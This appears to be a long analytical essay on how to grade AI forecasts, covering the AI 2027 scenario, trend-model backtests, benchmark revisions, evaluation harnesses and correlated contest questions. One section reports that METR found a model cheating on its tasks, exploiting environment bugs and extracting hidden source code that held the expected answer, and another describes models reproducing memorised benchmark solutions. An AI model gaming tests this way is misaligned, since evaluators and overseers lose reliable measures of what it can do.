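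When a quantity has not reached its predicted level, a grader can compare actual and predicted progress by the same date. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, about 0.19 times the predicted pace. This ratio depends on the scale used. If a quantity was predicted to quadruple and only doubled, it made a third of the predicted progress in absolute terms but half when measured in doublings.

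The multiplier is easy to understand, but it is not a proper score. The scenario follows a single path with no probabilities attached, so its authors could not improve their score by reporting their uncertainty honestly. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median date for the scenario's main events had slipped to 2028 and Lifland's was later still, and they disclosed in a footnote that their medians were later than the scenario's dates. They should therefore have expected a pace somewhat below 1, and the 65% figure can't show whether their actual beliefs were well calibrated. Averaging also lets errors cancel, so two wrong predictions with paces of 0.5 and 1.5 average to a perfect 1.

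The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and got between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it less informative than measures of what AI can do. Their argument is reasonable, and it led them to the less flattering figure. The choice matters because they use the multiplier to update their own forecast. The scenario's rapid takeoff would start in late 2027 at 65%, but in the spring at 84%.

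Their lowest mark was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI companies' software research. Its pace was only 17%, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. They thought uplift had since risen about as fast as predicted, but from that lower start. A reader who sees only the 17% would conclude that uplift had hardly risen.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the overall pace now looked more like 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which they wrote with a colleague, gives a range of 70% to 90% depending on the metrics and the averaging. Some of the rise reflects new data, but they also changed the set of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also left out a prediction about China's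 leading AI company because they had too little data on its computing budget. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it means the new figure isn't comparable with the old one as a grade for the scenario.

The worst miss in the update was on public salience, meaning how important people said AI was in a particular survey. The authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more salient than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters are far more likely to question a measure when it shows their forecast was wrong. Contest organisers avoid this by naming the source in advance and keeping to it.

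### Two curves for one forecast

The grade for METR's time horizon depends on what counts as the forecast. In a graph that the authors shared with the scenario, each doubling of the horizon at an 80% success rate took 15% less time than the one before. They meant the graph to represent the path in their timelines model that leads to a superhuman coder (an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers at every coding task, faster and more cheaply) in March 2027. But they drew it with a simplified formula and did not check it against the model. A critic writing as titotal later showed that hardly any of the model's paths to that date looked like the graph.

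Actual progress by the end of 2025 was 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph and 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model. The forecast was therefore far too fast by the first comparison and almost exactly right by the second.

Grading against either curve is defensible. The faulty curve is the one readers saw in the graph and may have relied on. The intended curve came from a model that had been public since April 2025, so the authors did not invent it to fit the results, although they apparently chose a central path from the model only after titotal's criticism. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both numbers, much as the RELM organisers scored both versions of a faulty earthquake forecast. But they introduced the result as "on pace" for the intended curve, so hurried readers will probably remember that curve's figure, 1.04.

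### Grading the story

*AI 2027* is mostly prose, and its authors judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. Several were worded so loosely that they could hardly turn out false. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would "struggle to get widespread usage" and that coding agents would sometimes save hours or even days. It also described companies training models to follow a written specification, which its authors admit was already happening when they published.

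The scenario also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not see much of this but counted the prediction as right in spirit, because people were using the agents more autonomously. A Metaculus administrator, bound by the written criteria, might well have ruled it wrong.

The authors reported misses. They had imagined the leading company's rivals being three to nine months behind, but later thought the real gap was zero to two months. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted. In 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it. The authors called this a potential counterexample but did not decide whether it counted, because their prediction covered only behaviour that users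 had not encouraged.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in the autumn of 2025, declared the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and put progress about one month behind. This grade is more favourable than the authors' own, but the two are closer than they sound. A delay of one month after six is a pace of 83%, while the authors' estimate of a 65% pace over the nine months to the end of 2025 is a delay of about three months. However, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still below the predicted 85% at the end of the year, so one month greatly understated the delay on at least that prediction.

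### Trend models tested on the past

A forecaster who uses a formula can run a first check immediately by fitting the formula to old data, using it to predict results that are already known, and measuring the error. Before anyone relies on the method, this backtest shows whether it would have worked in the past.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods this way and then published dated forecasts. The method they chose has two steps. It starts from Elo ratings, which Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without being told which model wrote which, calculates from their votes much as chess federations rate players. The best models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line over time, so the first step extends that line:

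Elo rating = c × release date + d

The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, σ, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and flattens out near 100%:

Benchmark score = σ(e × Elo rating + f)

The numbers c, d, e and f are fitted to the data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to models that were the best of their time. They fitted the curve to all models, assuming that a given rating means much the same ability in any model. This gave them more data for the curve than the few leading models alone would have.

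The backtest used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted by release date into four batches. Each method was fitted to the first batch and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. Only errors on models that were the best of their time counted. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 9.5 percentage points for the method with Elo ratings and 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from release dates. A method that replaced Elo with a general ability score, calculated from the benchmarks themselves, did best at 8.2 points, but the leading models often lacked the benchmark scores it needed.

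This is more testing than most published AI forecasts get, but it has limits. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be. The ranking of the six methods is also uncertain because there were few leading models to test on. The backtest mostly used question-and-answer benchmarks, whereas the forecasts concerned agents that carry out long tasks.

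Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025, covering three of the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, which had closed a month earlier. For two of the benchmarks, they gave a low figure for models run with simple tools and a high figure for models run with the best publicly known tools.

| Benchmark | Trend model's forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
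|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% (simple tools), 87% (best tools) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% (simple tools), 66% (best tools) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by about six points, less than the typical error in the backtest. It was slightly better than the survey's median and beat a forecast of no change. On Cybench the model's forecast was 16 points too low, again a little better than the survey. On RE-Bench it was far too low, while the survey was nearly exact. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be on the low side, because their data came mostly from before models like o1, which improve their answers by computing for longer. They also warned that nobody had put much effort into getting high scores on RE-Bench. The forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, where laboratories had been trying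 hardest. The warnings were therefore good, but they can't be scored because they didn't include numbers.

A formula with four fitted numbers was about as accurate as several hundred people on two of the three benchmarks, but three benchmarks are too few to show whether trend models beat crowds.

Nobody seems to have scored the low forecasts. They were for models run with one simple set of tools and limited to 50 messages and two million tokens (pieces of text). Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with those tools, while another team got 62.2% from the same model with more elaborate ones. Checking the 54% forecast would require running the best model of January 2026 with the old tools. Comparing it with 80.9% would not test it, because the forecast was only for models using those tools.

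Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Grading that forecast requires choosing a source of scores. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), which tracks models up to July 2026, draws on companies' launch announcements, copies of leaderboards and an independent test programme, and the scores from these sources can reach 90% at different times. By early 2026 OpenAI considered the benchmark too contaminated to measure frontier coding ability, which makes the date less informative whichever source a grader picks.

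A two-step method should let a grader see which step went wrong, but Elo ratings make this difficult because they rate a model only relative to the others in the pool, and the pool keeps changing. The top rating in March 2026 was 1,503, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That number can't be compared directly with a line fitted to the ratings of early 2025.

When titotal ran the timelines model behind *AI 2027* backwards, it fitted the past badly. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* blames a bug in the code and concedes that the model was not tested on past dates before publication. After the fix, the version with ever faster growth fitted well and the one with steady exponential growth fitted worse. The response describes the good fit as luck. Together with other corrections, the fix moved the median date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's settings,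 from August 2027 to November 2029. A backtest could have revealed the bug within days of the code being written, years before the forecast could be graded against events.

A backtest can rule out curves that fit past data badly, but it can't show which of the curves that fit well is right. Titotal showed that many different curves pass close to the same past time horizons and then diverge widely, and the forecasters agreed.

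### Which forecasts get graded

People who grade published forecasts choose which ones to revisit, whereas a contest scores every question that resolves. A reader who had broadly agreed with Levermore about the 2016 survey then looked at AI Impacts' next one, from 2022. Respondents had predicted that AI would take about five years to reach several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had already reached. Levermore had only glanced at the data but agreed that many of the forecasts looked bad. If he had graded the 2022 survey instead, readers would have had a much lower opinion of experts.

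Forecasters who grade themselves can reduce this problem by grading every prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published a tally of 59 of its predictions since 2018, with 31 hits, eight partial hits and 20 misses. The hit rate is 53%, or 59% if partial hits count half. It is good that the report publishes this record, but the rate is almost impossible to interpret without probabilities, because 53% would be very good for long shots and very poor for near-certainties. The report's makers also wrote the predictions and decided what counts as a partial hit. A separate page lists the predictions they got right.

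An outside grader has less reason to be lenient than a forecaster grading his own work, but he still has to decide what the text meant. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades the 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three of eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. "On track" is itself a forecast, since the predicted event has not happened yet. The grader lists the evidence that would change each verdict, so that it is harder to reinterpret the verdicts later. These lists are close to resolution criteria, but they were written two years after the essay, so they can constrain his grading only for the predictions that are still open.

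## Whether the outcomes are measured well enough

Graders of AI forecasts usually treat the outcome as known, although a benchmark score depends on more than the model. Costa turns his list of what determines a score into a formula, roughly:

Score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's ability, h is one version of one benchmark, p is the prompts and software around the model, r is the computing budget, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is random error. A model's harness is the software, tools and budget that evaluators use to run it. Forecasters mostly want to predict θ, but their questions resolve on the score. In several closely watched results of 2026, the other terms were large enough to change a question's resolution from No to Yes.

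### Three time horizons for one model

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

Chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

The S-shaped curve σ runs from 0 to 1, t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so the fitted value of h is the model's 50% time horizon.

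In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how an evaluator treats these attempts. Suppose one forecaster had given this model a 30% chance of "a measured 50% time horizon above 24 hours", and another had given it 60%.

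| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question resolves | Brier score for 30% | Brier score for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The first forecaster's score changes from good to poor, although the model and its attempts are the same in every row. Her position relative to the second forecaster changes even more, from 0.27 ahead to 0.33 behind. In a ten-question contest, this one ruling would move the gap between their average scores by 0.06, several times the margin between first and third place in some tournaments.

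METR's standard rule is sensible, since a model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the rule may give too low a value, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for judging risk, but a contest organiser could not decide the outcome the same way, because using the trend would favour forecasters who had extrapolated it.

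The question would have resolved No if its author had specified METR's standard method. If the author had named METR's public tracker instead, the question might have had no answer. The tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists only estimates that METR can vouch for, and by mid-August its update log had no entry for Sol. METR also warns there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so it could not have given a dependable Yes at a threshold of 24 hours.

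Asking for a ranking would not have avoided the problem, because Sol's rank also depends on which estimate is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

### Two harnesses on one day

ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the ARC-AGI series, consists of small games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported both scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one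 request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

The harness mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at "low" effort to 62.7% at "max", and "none" scored twice as high as "low". The higher headline score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a spending limit would not have settled which score a resolver should use.

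OpenAI had drawn attention to the harness in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI staff turned on two settings. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

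Both positions are reasonable. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends the settings its customers use. ARC Prize's approach is better for comparing models, and OpenAI's is better for finding out what people can do with a model. A forecaster asked for "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" can't tell which conditions apply. Naming the official source in the question doesn't help, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

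A threshold of "human level" would be just as ambiguous. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. But the score also depends on how many moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

News reports make this worse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A question that resolves according to "credible media reports" could easily be resolved using a comparison like that.

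### Revised tests

METR's time horizons have also changed because METR improved its tasks and its statistics. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and ran on different software. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the answer to a question on whether it exceeded three hours would have changed from No to Yes. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because time horizons mostly rose for recent models and fell for old ones, progress looked faster, with the doubling time since 2023 dropping from 165 days to 131.

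In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to the same post, the results were still sensitive to defensible choices. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The answer to a question about whether AI could handle a full eight-hour working day would have depended on whether the public tasks were included. Anthropic, which developed the model, said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

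METR also found that succeeding on more tasks can lower a model's 50% time horizon. When it replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

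The tasks changed again in November 2026 with METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a horizon of about one human work week for recent models including GPT-6 Astra, but it relies on another outlet's account of the update. If that estimate is right, a question on whether any model would pass 24 hours by the end of 2026 would resolve Yes, provided its rules accept the new tasks.

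FrontierMath needed a larger correction. Epoch AI first checked a random sample of the problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In a later analysis, it assumed an error rate of 10%, which it called conservative. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed.

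A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. The corrections therefore raised scores across the board but left the order of the models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Questions about which company leads would mostly have had the same answer after the revision, but questions about whether a score passes a threshold might not. The median forecast in AI Digest's 2025 survey was almost exactly right, but the outcome was measured on the old version. The same models would presumably have scored higher on the corrected problems, so the median would have been too low.

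Tier 4, the hardest part of the new version, has only 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on it. The benchmark is therefore saturated, meaning that top scores are too close to the ceiling to separate the best models. The sound version may have been useful to forecasters for only about three months after its release.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

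In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in AI Digest's question. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. For one problem, a solution passed only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description.

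The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 had trouble with, but it means that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were extremely difficult or impossible to pass through skill alone. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The survey's median of 88%, the Metaculus median of 94.2% and the 85% in *AI 2027* were all higher. These forecasters may have overestimated progress in programming, or they may just have assumed that the benchmark worked.

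A model can pass a flawed test if it remembers the answer, and OpenAI found evidence of this too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six points on the full benchmark. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was supposed to fix. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it had a stake in the decision to abandon it, but it published examples from its own model as well as its rivals'. It audited only problems that a model had struggled with, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass.

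OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the problems are sound, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some broken problems have tests that let incomplete solutions pass, so in this case errors could push scores up or down.

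Broken tasks limit time horizon estimates in a similar way. METR (2026) explains that if broken tasks kept every model below a 98% success rate, every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero. A question about very reliable AI could then never resolve Yes, however good the models became.

### Costa's audit

Costa asked whether the public record as a whole is good enough to support dated forecasts. His audit is a single-author preprint covering evidence up to 12 August 2026. Its 62 AI systems are a selection rather than a complete list, so its percentages may not hold for the whole field.

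He originally wanted to forecast capabilities from training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Only seven of his 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems that anyone can download had compute estimates, but METR had measured none of them. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 of the 27 had no compute estimate. Filling in the missing values as if they were missing at random would ignore the fact that companies choose what to disclose.

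Of the 71 quantitative results and estimates in the audit, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These share tasks and statistical methods, so a mistake such as the one METR corrected in March can affect many of them at once. Costa does not blame METR for this, and notes that METR's documentation made his analysis possible.

He also tested whether the two versions of METR's measure are interchangeable, by fitting a line to seven models measured with both:

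log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves doubling times unchanged. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, if one model's horizon was twice another's under the old version, it would be about 2.3 times as long under the new one (2^1.206 ≈ 2.31). Progress would appear about 20% faster on the new scale. A forecast doubling time of 165 days under the old version would correspond to about 137 days under the new one, close to the 131 that METR reported.

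The slope is less certain than the interval suggests. Costa used values from August, after the March correction had lowered the results for recent models. The same calculation on the figures METR published in January gives about 1.26, but only about 1.03 without the two GPT-4 models. Most of the evidence for a change of scale therefore comes from two closely related old models. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models measured with both versions.

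He proposes that every dated forecast come with a record of six things:

- The exact target, and the population of systems or tasks it covers.
- The benchmark and its version, how its problems get revised, and how to convert scores between versions.
- The exact model, surrounding software, tools, judge and computing budget.
- The data that link progress to whatever is supposed to drive it, and how the forecaster handled missing values.
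- The sources, how far they depend on each other, and any independent replications.
- A backtest fixed in advance, with proper scoring rules or a check of how often the intervals contain the outcome.

The second and third items would have prevented most of the disputes above. The other four matter more for a forecast built on a trend than for a single probability entered in a contest, and asking every entrant for all six would probably deter most of them. An organiser could instead write the second and third items into the question.

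### What question writers can do

The easiest remedy is for the question to specify the version, the harness, the computing budget and the rule for cheating. This settles which score counts, but a question writer can only specify what already exists. Someone writing about ARC-AGI-3 before September 2026 would naturally have specified the harness then in use, and "above 90%" would have resolved No for Astra, although it scored 99.9% with the other harness. That ruling would be correct, but many readers would think it failed to count a milestone that had been reached.

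A question should also specify which day's figures will be used for scoring, because METR can revise a horizon after publishing it. FluSight's organisers set such a date for their clinic data. The drawback is that an error found the next day stays in the figures used for scoring.

Keeping test problems private and unchanged makes it harder for companies to train on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Although FrontierMath is private, OpenAI owns 300 of its questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of those, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Secrecy also means fewer outsiders can spot mistakes, which may be one reason so many FrontierMath errors lasted until 2026. Freezing a test preserves its errors, so organisers could publish results on both the frozen and the corrected versions, much as RELM did with its faulty earthquake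 forecasts.

Independent re-runs would reduce the dependence on companies' own figures, but they take time and require access to the models. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, which usually takes at least one to two weeks. It skips some releases, and in August it had still not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A later re-run may be impossible if the company has withdrawn the model. This is partly why METR re-measured only 14 of 33 models for version 1.1. Outside evaluators are also not always fully independent. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR (2026) says the review did not change its conclusions.

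Contests also need a rule for benchmarks that disappear or change, as OpenAI's persuasion category and OSWorld's tasks did in 2025. An organiser can cancel the question, use the last valid score or move to a successor. Benchmarks often go out of use because models have nearly reached the maximum score, so cancelling will tend to remove questions on which progress was fast and deny credit to forecasters who expected it. Using the last valid score has a similar effect if progress continues after measurement stops. Naming a successor in advance works only if the successor is sound. A rule that followed OpenAI's recommendation would have moved the question from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, which turned out to have many of the same flaws.

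When an outcome remains disputed, graders can score the forecasts under each plausible resolution and see whether the ranking changes. Levermore did something similar when he gave a range for the number of milestones met in the 2016 survey. Graders can also combine the resolutions. If they give weight w to Yes, a forecast of p gets:

w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p² = (p − w)² + w(1 − w)

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the forecaster who said 30% beats the one who said 60% whenever the weight w is below 45%, so graders who disagree about the exact weight could still agree on who did better. But forecasters do best under this rule by reporting the weight they expect the graders to choose. If they know about the rule beforehand, they have a reason to predict the graders' doubts as well as the model's ability. The rule is therefore safer as a check on a published ranking than as the main way to score forecasts.

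### Firmer outcomes

Some AI milestones depend much less on these choices. In an externally graded competition such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, the problems are new and the organisers set the gold-medal standard for human contestants. Question writers still have to specify whether an AI system must work under the same conditions as the contestants and whether the official graders must mark its answers.

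Even expert grading can leave some doubt about a score. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard in June 2026 to judge proofs written by AI. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. The final scores were slightly uncertain, but only because a few answers fell very close to that line.

A formally checked proof leaves even less to judgement. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. If the question is whether any AI system will produce such a proof of a named theorem by a certain date, a proof found with any harness and any budget would count. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem, and to decide how much human help is allowed.

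Another advantage of unsolved problems is that they have no answer key that could leak or contain errors. Epoch AI's *AI in math* announces a benchmark of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. People could still dispute credit. The AI systems at Harvard were especially good at finding obscure references, so one of them might "solve" an Erdős problem by locating a forgotten solution.

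These outcomes are concentrated in mathematics, but people usually want forecasts about a wider range of work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even METR's tasks are too tidy to represent that range. He says that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. In its November update, METR moved towards messier work by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A forecast about that task would be more relevant to automated research than one about an Olympiad medal, but its resolution would depend on the opinions of one organisation's staff.

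## How many independent tests AI progress offers

Even if better measurement settled the outcome of every question in an AI contest, the questions would not be independent, because a strong new model can raise the top score on most benchmarks within a few weeks. A contest with 40 questions may then provide only a handful of independent tests, and its ranking may mostly reflect who guessed the general pace of progress that year.

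### Forty questions worth less than five

The sample sizes given earlier for comparing two forecasters assumed independent questions. Suppose instead that a forecaster's scores on n questions all have the same standard deviation, s, and that every pair of scores has correlation r. The variance of her average score is then:

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent questions it would be s²/n. The n correlated questions therefore carry as much information about her average as this number of independent ones:

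Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 40 questions with a correlation (r) of 0.2, the effective number of independent questions is 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.2), or about 4.5. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 in this case.

| Correlation between scores | 10 questions | 40 questions | 100 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 20 |
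| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which most people would ignore, cuts 100 questions to about 17.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Published correlations between benchmarks are high, but they may not be a good estimate of r. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, so models that rank high on one benchmark usually rank high on the others. Subject makes little difference: the median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model predicts scores on 39 benchmarks well.

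Other analyses mostly agree. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounts for 79.4% of it. The paper notes, however, that a principal component also includes noise specific to individual benchmarks. Four factors scored better than one on a common statistical criterion, although according to the paper the extra factors carry little shared variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounts for about 90% of the variation in five benchmarks. But the paper also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models, so this exception is tentative.

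Epoch AI's figure of 0.73 is the wrong correlation to use for r in the formula, where it would make 40 questions equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The figure describes how scores vary from one model to another, and part of it comes from comparing old models with new ones, which, as Epoch AI points out, differ on almost any task when released years apart. A forecaster already knows that next year's models will be better than last year's, and she is scored on what she failed to expect.

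An invented example shows how different the two correlations can be. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a model's general capability and a part specific to that benchmark. Across models, general capability has a standard deviation of 20 points and the specific part has one of 10. The correlation between two benchmarks is:

20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.80

Now suppose forecasters can predict the general capability of next December's best model to within a standard deviation of 5 points, but can predict the specific parts only to within 10. The correlation between their errors on the two benchmarks is:

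5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.20

If instead general capability were uncertain by 20 points and the benchmark-specific parts by only 5, the errors would have a correlation of 0.94. Forecasts made shortly before OpenAI announced o3 may have been closer to this case, since o3 scored higher than expected on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

The results so far give only a rough idea of how many independent tests AI progress offers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters had underestimated progress on all four AI outcomes it highlighted. Four independent, unbiased errors would all fall on the same side one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the errors were linked. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, the errors did not all fall on the same side, since the median forecast was too low on four benchmarks and too high on the fifth.

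A single contest, however large, also could not measure the correlation well. Each round provides only one draw of the shared surprise, which cannot be distinguished within that round from a bias common to all forecasters. The value of 0.2 is therefore illustrative rather than estimated until there are several rounds to separate the two.

Results measured with the same instrument can also have linked errors. Costa calculated how concentrated the sources of his 71 results were by summing the squares of each source's share, which gave 0.542. The reciprocal, 1.85, is the number of equally used sources that would give the same concentration. If METR's tasks make recent models look too capable, the results of all questions that resolve on a METR time horizon will be wrong in the same direction.

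### Outcomes that companies control

Some of the dependence between questions comes from a few companies' decisions about what to train, test and publish. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to the LM Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena). That version differed substantially from the model Meta released. A forecaster who had judged the released model correctly could still have predicted the wrong leaderboard score.

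Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chipmakers adopted it as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An entry in a public contest is unlikely to change a laboratory's plans, but a widely read scenario might, and its author would then get credit for predicting something the scenario helped cause.

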